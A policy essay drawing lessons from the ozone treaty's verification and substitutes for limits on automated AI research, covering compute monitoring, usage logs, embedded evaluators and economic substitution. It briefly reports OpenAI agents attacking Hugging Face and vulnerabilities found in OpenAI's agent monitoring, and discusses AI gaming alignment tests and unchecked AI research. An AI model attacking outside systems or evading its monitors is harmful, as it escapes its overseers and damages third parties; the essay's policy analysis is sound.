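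Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations, and the group would count the donation towards the minimum. A donor has little influence over what the recipients discover, so it has less to gain from calling capabilities work safety work. But outsiders would need access to the new model to study its particular faults.

As an alternative to publication, the group suggests that outside auditors check whether the safety compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company's frontier models would gain from any insights from that research. The regulator would then raise or lower the safety share based on their findings. This would keep useful secrets from competitors, but the estimate would be about as uncertain as METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic.

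Some of the people for the job are already in place. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Amodei has also suggested that new legislation could empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted. The same centre could decide which categories of work are exempt, though checking that companies stay within those exemptions would be a separate job.

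The ozone timetable would not work for individual models. Requests had to arrive nine months before the decision, so a 60-day wait would end long before a company got an answer. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about five more of its strongest models in those nine months. A regulator would have to approve categories and amounts in advance, perhaps once a year, and let companies use them without asking each time. Only unusual requests, such as a security repair that the older models had failed to make, would need a decision within days.

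## Whether compliance could be verified

An exemption for a fixed amount of compute works only if someone can check how much a company used. The ozone treaty relied mostly on paperwork to verify compliance, but the worst known breach never appeared in the paperwork and was found by scientists measuring the air.

### Reports, licences and a committee

Governments had few CFC producers to watch. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply in the 1980s, and each plant was a large, fixed site with sales records. Under Article 7 of the treaty, every government reports each year's production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat by the end of the following September. Comparing the reports provides a partial check. If one country reports shipping 100 tonnes of CFC-12 to another, which reports receiving 60, either a report is wrong or 40 tonnes went missing.

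The system also had to protect trade secrets, because in a country with a single CFC plant, the national production figure is that plant's output. The Secretariat publishes totals in weighted tonnes for whole groups of chemicals, which makes it hard for competitors to work out how much of each chemical the plant made.

Smuggling grew quickly as the 1996 ban approached. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. A federal tax on the chemical had reached $5.35 a pound by 1995, while countries that were still producing it sold it for a fraction of the American price. Estimates of the illegal trade worldwide in the mid-1990s range from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. In Miami, customs officers ranked CFCs second only to drugs among contraband by value. Much of the gas arrived labeled as recycled CFC-12, which importers could still bring in legally. Pure recycled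 CFC-12 is the same molecule as new CFC-12, so officers could not tell them apart by testing a cylinder.

In 1997, the parties agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of controlled chemicals. Customs officers could then ask to see a licence, and officials in some exporting countries began to consult the importing country before approving a shipment. Smuggling into industrialised countries faded over the following years, partly because the old cars and refrigerators that used the chemicals were scrapped.

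The Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties elected by the rest, handles the cases of governments that miss their targets. Another party, the Secretariat or the government itself can bring a case. The committee asks the government for an explanation and works out a timetable with it. It can recommend aid, a formal warning or, in the worst case, the loss of trading rights under the treaty. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The parties agreed on a later one, restricted Russian exports in the meantime and helped pay for converting the industry. Russian plants stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, which also cut off one of the smugglers' main sources.

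This procedure suits a government that admits it is in trouble. It is of little use against a breach that nobody has reported.

### The CFC-11 case

By 2010, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero everywhere. Old insulating foam still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have declined slowly. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

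Scientists estimated emissions from the total amount of CFC-11 in the air. The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes, and sunlight destroys about 2% of that a year, or 110,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 60,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues found that the decline in concentrations had slowed by about half after 2012. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a source in the north. Changes in how air moves through the stratosphere could explain part of the slowdown, and the team warned that the increase in emissions might be as little as half their main estimate.

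A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Matthew Rigby and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma take frequent air samples, and their CFC-11 readings jumped when the wind came from certain directions. Rigby's team used weather models to calculate which regions that air had crossed. The increase in eastern China's emissions came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because much of the world has no station close enough.

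Investigators on the ground had meanwhile found out what the gas was for. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that works undercover, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam insulation, mainly because it was cheap. The New York Times had found similar evidence in Shandong a few weeks earlier. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand companies that year and reported few violations, far too few to account for the measurements. But emissions then fell quickly, as two further papers showed in 2021:

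| Measurement | CFC-11, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Rise in global emissions after 2012 (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) | 13,000 ± 5,000 |
| Rise in eastern China, from 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) | 7,000 ± 3,000 |
| Fall in global emissions from 2018 to 2019 (Montzka and colleagues, 2021) | 18,000 ± 6,000 |
| Remaining emissions from eastern China in 2019 (Park and colleagues, 2021) | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

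The licences could not have revealed this, because a chemical made and sold in the same country never crosses a border. The evidence was in the atmosphere, where no government could alter it, and research groups in several countries had measured it separately. The same instruments later showed that emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their earlier level, so nobody had to rely on the Chinese government's account.

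Even so, detection took more than five years. A 60-day waiting period for an AI model would have ended about thirty times over.

### What outsiders can measure

The nearest AI counterpart to the air samples is probably electricity. Training takes power and gives off heat, whatever the company reports.

The threshold in California's and New York's laws is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, the run needs about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so together they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. Epoch AI has tracked the largest data centres since 2025 through satellite images and building permits, so outsiders can see that a site of this size exists.

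Power records don't show what a data centre is computing. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, and the run described above would take less than 5% of that. The rest might be used to answer customers' questions, train something else or test a model for safety. Power records can put an upper limit on how much compute a company has, which would help to enforce a cap on compute. They would be almost useless for enforcing a waiting period, because the same chips draw similar power whether they run the old model or the new one.

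Anyone enforcing a schedule of limits would have to verify that a company did or did not carry out a large training run, that it did or did not use a particular model for capabilities research, and that work under an exemption was what the company claimed. The evidence available for each differs a good deal:

| Evidence | Large training run | Use of a model in research | Exempted work | Status in late 2026 |
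|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Shows capacity only | None | None | In use |
| Chip location checks | Helps to find the sites | None | None | Early software |
| Monitors on chips and networks | Good in principle | Weak | Could measure the amount | Research |
| Filed fingerprints | Identify the finished model | Identify the model, if an inspector can see what is running | Same | Hashing is routine, but outside checks of training are research |
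| Usage logs | Good if complete | The most direct evidence | Good, with an expert reader | Companies keep their own |
| Embedded evaluators | Good | Good | Depends on judgement | Began at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | Good | Good while people do the work | Patchy | Partial legal protection |

### Large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed plan for verifying training. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, power monitoring, challenge inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of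 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

Software can already help a country find out where its chips are. A chip exchanges messages with a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips.

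The chips sold before any such rule are harder to account for. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is more than four times what the run above would need if the chips were as powerful as H100s. The range is also much wider than for CFC smuggling in the 1990s. Its top is more than ten times its bottom, whereas the highest CFC estimate was little more than twice the lowest.

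Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine whether the chips are training a model or serving one to customers. During ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, which takes far more traffic between machines than serving customers does. A monitor could in principle measure this traffic without reading the data. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and later replace some of the inspections with tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which are still under development.

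Fingerprints could also help to confirm what a company says about a run. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes roughly this:

1. While the model trains, the chips regularly record a hash of its weights.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and code for each stretch of training.
3. An inspector picks some stretches at random and reruns them.
4. If the results match the next hashes, the record describes the training that really took place.

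Rerunning 1% of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would take 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is feasible. But two runs with the same setup can differ slightly in how the chips round numbers, and even the smallest difference changes the hash. Researchers have worked on making training repeatable enough for this check, but no AI agreement uses it yet.

Verification tools don't each have to be perfect if several work separately. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), conclude that governments could eventually use six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three approaches that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. If each had a 30% chance of catching a forbidden run, and they failed independently, all six would miss it about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so governments would catch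 it about 88% of the time. Real checks would fail together more often than this, since a government able to defeat one might be able to defeat another. Baker and colleagues also list a good deal of research that is needed before governments could use these approaches.

### The use of a model inside the company

The waiting periods that Amodei and Wang propose, and the one Anthropic has adopted, depend on whether a new model is being used to build its successor, which is the hardest of these facts to observe. Writing code for a customer and writing code for a successor are the same kind of work, often done in the same data centre, and nothing leaves the building when the work is internal.

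The hash that a developer files under Wang's plan shows which model has to wait and when the wait began. To establish what the model did during the wait, an auditor also needs to see which models are running and who is giving them work, which requires access to the company's logs.

Companies already keep such records because they monitor their own AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR established roughly how many OpenAI agents took part and how many messages they had exchanged, and published its findings about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system OpenAI had used up to July 21 and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

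With complete logs, an auditor would need to read only a manageable random sample of sessions. Suppose 1% of a new model's sessions during the wait were forbidden research. The chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ, so reading 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor recognised only half of the forbidden sessions, the sample would have to be about 600. The method would be much weaker if the forbidden work were rare but valuable, such as a single session that produced a far better training method.

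Employees are the other source of evidence. Today, if a company started using a new model before its waiting period ended, hundreds of its engineers would notice, so it could hardly hide the breach from them. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations for governments, calls for protected channels for employees at frontier companies to report dangers to the right government office without fear of retaliation. California's SB 53 protects some of these employees, but mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and mainly when they report a serious danger or a violation of that law. An ordinary engineer who reported a breach of a waiting period might not qualify, so a new law would need to extend the protection.

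This source will also shrink as automation advances. If agents do most of the research, fewer people will know what any model is working on. The rule would then depend more on logs, just when the risk it addresses is greatest.

### Exempted work

Exempted use was easier to check under the ozone treaty. A country with an essential-use exemption had to account each year for the CFCs it had made, used and still held in stock. If it had permission for 200 tonnes and its inhaler factories used 150, it had to explain the other 50. An exemption for a fixed amount of compute would allow similar bookkeeping if monitors or logs could reliably count the compute hours used.

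Checking the purpose is closer to the problem customs officers had with recycled CFCs. An hour of compute spent on safety is physically identical to one spent on capabilities, and the company that labels it has a reason to call it safety. An evaluator would have to read the experiments and find out how the company used the results. Finding code from an exempted project in the next model's training would be good evidence that the exemption had helped capabilities. But that evidence would often arrive after the wait had ended, so it would be more useful for deciding whether to renew an exemption than for stopping misuse of the current one.

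### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They are also the only tool already in use that could help with all three kinds of check.

Outsiders gained considerably more access to AI companies' models during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, run from mid-February to mid-March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders use their most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning these write before they answer. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's own report on the dangers of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a small, questionably worded staff survey, and had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating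 it fully. Outsiders could reach this judgement largely by examining the company's reasoning, without working on site.

The terms of the review were still weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to censor or veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change.

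In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article for a Japanese news site, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that under the newer arrangement, six METR staff have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Anthropic was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

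METR's assessment of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic is the best test of such access so far. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data covered each stage of training and the compute it used, and included forecasts for a future model. No earlier outside study had access to as much data. An evaluator with the same data could probably tell whether a company had carried out a large training run.

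The public got much less information than METR did. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason for withholding these is plausible, because they would help a rival decide where to spend its money. But a regulator would need much the same information to set the weights for a cap on compute, so the measurements most useful for checking a limit may be the ones a company most wants to keep secret.

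METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to state whether its findings depended on that material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic over whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. The Ozone Secretariat treats a country with one CFC plant in roughly the same way, publishing the total and keeping the details private. But the Secretariat applies a rule that all the parties agreed to, while Anthropic decided for itself what to remove.

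The check closest to a limit on research never took place. Anthropic had proposed in September that companies measure how they divide their compute, and wrote that outside evaluators would monitor such figures. During the same assessment, Anthropic dropped METR's planned examination of the split between capabilities and safety. METR was working by invitation, so it could not insist on the examination.

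There are also smaller problems with the evaluator's independence and security. One member of the METR team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR noted that its readiness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

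Companies might give a government figures that they would not publish. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) proposes that frontier developers send the federal government confidential reports on automated research every quarter, and report any major change within four business days. This would be closer to the ozone treaty's national reporting, but much faster. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach California has already taken in SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can check the claims. The law also has companies send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company's own summary is far from proof, but a regulator could compare it with the logs. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full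 METR assessment.

### How good verification has to be

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and use of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Most of the tools above support this claim for training runs and compute. The claim is more doubtful for internal use, because nearly all the evidence comes from the company's own records.

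Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and sets a lower standard. Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and nobody in that field expects to catch every offender. On this view, a government will comply if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the resulting loss is large enough. Suppose a country would gain 10 units from a secret training programme and lose 50 if others found out. It does better to comply if the chance of detection is above 20%, which several imperfect tools together might well achieve.

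Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The examples are rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in compute, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Outsiders can reliably detect only the increase in compute. Wagman concedes that embedded evaluators solve the problem inside a company but not between rival countries. The Chinese government, for example, has little reason to trust an American evaluator's account of an American company.

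Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could find true or false. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on those tests. This is a serious problem for rules that let a company proceed once its safeguards are "adequate", but much less of one for a rule that a model must wait 60 days, because the claim that it waited is either true or false.

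Taylor (2026), who set up the American government's AI standards centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that capabilities are improving rapidly while the capacity to check AI systems is not. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools to close this gap. In 2026, AI systems could produce mathematical proofs that a computer could check line by line, but nobody has an equivalent way to check a company's claim that it kept its new model away from its researchers.

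The main weakness in Wagman's standard is that it works only if the cheater can still be punished afterwards. China's foam makers could gain only a cheaper product, and the authorities could still close them down years later. But if a secret AI programme made a country strong enough to ignore sanctions, so that it stood to lose 5 units instead of 50, even certain detection would not deter it from cheating to gain 10. Other governments would have to discover the programme before it made the country that strong. Research at Anthropic may be doubling in speed, so they might have months rather than the five years they had with CFC-11.

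## Whether automated AI research has a substitute

Few companies had much reason to cheat on the CFC ban, because most could buy a substitute that did the same job. An AI company that had to stop using its newest models for research would also look for a substitute, but one that worked as well might be equally dangerous.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont spent the 1970s defending CFCs. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious danger, but a spokesman warned that the industries involved contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why the company later supported a ban.

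CFCs had become a poor business. When Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, producers had more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped paying for this research in the early 1980s, when the threat of further regulation receded. Its later chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

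In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began working out what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted that output should not rise further, and in September DuPont publicly backed international limits. In March 1988, the NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

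DuPont said it had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the science and the fear of strict American rules both mattered, but that DuPont also had a commercial motive. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Making them took sophisticated chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so only a few large companies could compete.

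Customers would accept the higher price because the chemical was a tiny part of the cost of what they sold. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs (the numbers are invented). A substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or less than 4%. But no refrigerator maker would pay even that while its rivals could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting them. The market also had to be international, because the American restrictions on sprays had already cost American producers about a fifth of world sales.

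DuPont could also gain from the old product, because a limit on supply would raise the price of CFCs, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* points out. The article quotes a DuPont manager who said that chemical companies make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The timeline in Smith (1998), *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, shows that the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, which contradicts some observers' suggestion that DuPont supported the ban because its patents were running out.

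DuPont did not get everything it wanted. The transition was shorter than the 20 to 30 years it had hoped for, and Congress taxed away part of the extra profit on CFCs. Electronics companies had been buying the most profitable of the remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based cleaning or began making boards that needed no cleaning, so they never bought DuPont's replacement.

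### What the ban was worth to the United States

Cheap substitutes kept the estimated cost of the treaty very low. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for the United States:

| Billions of 1985 dollars | All parties follow the treaty | United States makes the cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
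| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. A forecast that far ahead depends heavily on its assumptions, and critics have challenged it on different grounds. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubted that cost-benefit analysis was a reliable method. Lieberman argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, that the benefits were considerably lower than claimed and the costs substantial.

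Even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold and understated the costs tenfold, the treaty would still have brought the United States $357 billion in benefits at a cost of $210 billion. With the same adjustments, the costs of acting alone would have exceeded the benefits. Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, which stops at 2060, has a much lower ratio of benefits to costs than the agency's original estimates, with costs of $235 billion and net benefits of about $900 billion.

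The loss from giving something up is roughly how much worse the next best option is. For CFCs, that option was a somewhat more expensive refrigerant. If automated AI research has no good substitute, restricting it means losing the value of whatever progress it would have produced.

### Whether the substitutes or the controls came first

The title of political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* sums up the dispute over whether substitutes or controls came first. If the substitutes came first, governments banned only what industry was ready to abandon, and the treaty offers few lessons for anyone who lacks a substitute. But if the controls came first, a limit can bring substitutes into existence.

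European officials at the time favoured the first explanation. They suspected that American companies had secretly developed replacements and wanted a treaty to help sell them. Sunstein also links the industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe's history suggests a mixture of the two. Chemists had found suitable molecules before the treaty, but the factories and the customers willing to pay came after it. Electronics companies also found methods that the chemical industry had not planned for.

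The ozone treaty gives some support to people who would limit AI research before anyone knows what could replace it. Users of CFC-113 had not found a substitute either when the treaty was signed in 1987, but they knew they needed a way to clean circuit boards without chlorine. It is harder to say what an AI company would need a substitute for automated research to do.

### When the service is also the hazard

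In an online discussion of the treaty started by Tom Dlal, one commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", partly because companies could switch technologies so easily. Another replied that AI is also concentrated in a handful of companies. That is true, but it doesn't answer the point about switching. The fuller argument below is drawn here, not taken from that discussion:

1. Customers bought CFCs to keep things cold, to clean parts or to make foam.
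2. The harm came from the chlorine, which none of these jobs required.
3. A chemical without chlorine could therefore do the job and leave the ozone layer alone.
4. An AI company automates its research in order to make its models more capable sooner.
5. People who want limits are afraid of models becoming more capable faster than anyone can make them safe.
6. A substitute that gave the company equally fast progress would therefore be equally dangerous.

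The fifth step is only partly right. Speed is one danger. Another is that AI systems might do the research with nobody checking them, and could build their own flaws or aims into the next model. Human researchers working at the same speed would remove much of this second danger, but not the danger from speed.

The fourth step describes what the company wants, but its customers may want something else. Few people outside the industry care how soon a better training method arrives. They want working software, medical advice or new drugs, and some of these don't require faster AI research. So a substitute could satisfy the public without satisfying the company. The argument is strongest if the "service" means rapid progress for AI companies, and weaker if it means what everyone else gets out of AI.

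### Replacing AI researchers with people or chips

Human researchers are the obvious substitute for automated ones. If Cotra's very uncertain estimate is right, automated research at Anthropic is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in research labour, so giving it up entirely would remove about nine-tenths of the company's research labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. At that pace, hiring would take between two and three and a half years to make up the loss, assuming that enough good researchers exist. A rule that barred only the newest model would cause a much smaller loss, because the company could keep using the previous one.

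The company could also buy more chips, which would let its researchers run more experiments and spend less time choosing between them. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 2% more compute per researcher. If it is zero, the company needs researchers and compute in a fixed ratio, so extra compute is useless without more researchers.

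Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number in two ways and got very different answers. They used 27 observations of wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute could readily replace labour. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

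Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution. But models also grew, so each large experiment needed more compute, and the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Nobody can tell from these data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's assumption would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

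Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That figure comes from an existing economic model rather than new data, and it applies to the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments.

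The choice makes an enormous difference. In the usual formula, research effort is (½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *K* is compute, *L* is labour, and *r* is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. Giving the two inputs equal weight, as Cotra does, the formula yields the compute a company would need to keep its research going at the same rate:

| Elasticity | After losing half its research labour | After losing nine-tenths |
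|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 1.6 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 (the case Cotra's calculation assumes) | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's value, used here as an illustration) | 3.6 times | No amount is enough |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Under the assumptions in the top row, a company whose compute grew at that rate could make up for losing nine-tenths of its labour in about nine months. In that case, a ban on automated researchers would slow the company only briefly unless the law also capped compute.

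If compute and labour replace each other easily, a shortage of compute is less likely to stop runaway progress in AI research, and a company can get around a limit on AI labour by buying more compute. If they don't, the limit is very effective, but runaway progress was less likely to begin with. A regulator who doesn't know the elasticity of substitution would do better to restrict both compute and AI labour.

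### Narrow tools and the models that already exist

Companies could keep some of the speed by using AI tools that do one part of the research. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Some of this work can only speed things up so much. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a chip's calculations. If that code is already half as efficient as it could be, no tool can more than double its speed, so progress would be rapid but soon end.

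But a narrow tool isn't necessarily safe. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities affect whether progress in algorithms sustains itself. By this reasoning, a narrow tool for discovering drugs would be a good substitute, but an equally narrow tool for designing training methods would be among the most dangerous to exempt.

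Using existing models more widely is the alternative that would most clearly separate service from hazard. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Many businesses could presumably get much more out of the models they already have. Wider use would do little for patients whose diseases are too hard for those models to help with. It would also eventually speed up AI research, because AI companies would earn more money to buy chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger economic loop to work more slowly.

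| Substitute | Keeps AI progress fast? | Reduces the danger of unchecked AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Only after years of hiring | Yes |
| Older models | Mostly | A little |
| More compute | Uncertain | Only if people do the research |
| Narrow tools | For some tasks | Partly, depending on the task |
| Wider use of existing models | No | Yes |

The closest equivalent to removing the chlorine from CFCs may be Tadepalli's idea of limiting AI's efficiency gains while its capability keeps growing. In that model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Without extra compute or staff, progress runs away only if both improve fast enough. The central estimate is that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time cumulative research doubles, barely above the twofold gain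 needed. Reducing the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent runaway progress in the model, even if AI kept learning new tasks just as quickly.

If this were right, a regulator could remove one large hazard and leave much of the service alone. But the central estimate has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, where anything above 1 is enough. At the top of that interval, the cut would have to be 60% rather than 6%. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need and doesn't cover fully automated research. Customers want cheaper as well as better AI, so they would still give something up. A very capable model could also be dangerous even if it arrived at a steady pace.

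### Substitutes that bring new problems

Even chemists did not find a harmless replacement for CFCs at the first attempt. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which still contain some chlorine. The best HCFCs were a great improvement, with HCFC-123 doing less than 2% of the damage of CFC-12. Environmental groups still wanted to ban many HCFCs, and in 1990 Congress adopted limits that included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used.

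DuPont objected that even the possibility of a ban would discourage companies from building HCFC plants, and that their customers would then keep using CFCs longer. The objection was self-interested but reasonable, since nobody wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a factory that may soon have to close. The environmental groups could reply that once the factories existed, their owners would fight to keep them. HFCs solved the chlorine problem, and carmakers quickly adopted one of them, HFC-134a, for air conditioning, though some car executives were already worried about its effect on the climate. Two decades after the CFC treaty, DuPont supported phasing out HFCs too.

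An AI company that replaced restricted labour with compute would build up a larger stock of chips, which it could use for automated research as soon as the limit ended. Limits on the first stage of training could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a danger Kaplan raised in objecting to a cap on loss. Greater use of existing models would give more people a reason to oppose any later restriction on them.

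A regulator could avoid DuPont's objection with older AI models. These already exist, so a law could let companies use them for research until a fixed date without discouraging anyone from building them. Extra data centres are more like the HCFC plants. Their owners would want to recover the cost, and a regulator who had encouraged the construction would find it hard to close the centres.

### Who could profit from a limit

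The ozone controls divided the chemical industry. The large producers gained new markets, while small ones, especially in developing countries, could not make the complicated substitutes and lost business. Buyers each paid a little more. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers' resulting alliance with environmental groups as one of "the green and the greedy", and suggest that regulators look for similar splits in other industries. They did not expect such a helpful split over climate change, because the costs of climate controls would fall on a few industries and the benefits would be spread across everybody. Limits on AI research look more like the climate case they describe.

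Businesses that sell monitoring software, security checks or model evaluations would still gain customers. But these tools do not replace the product that a frontier company gives up. DuPont could sell the same customers a more expensive refrigerant in place of the old one. An AI company that has to delay its next model and buy monitoring software has two costs and nothing new to sell, unless it can sell the software to its rivals.

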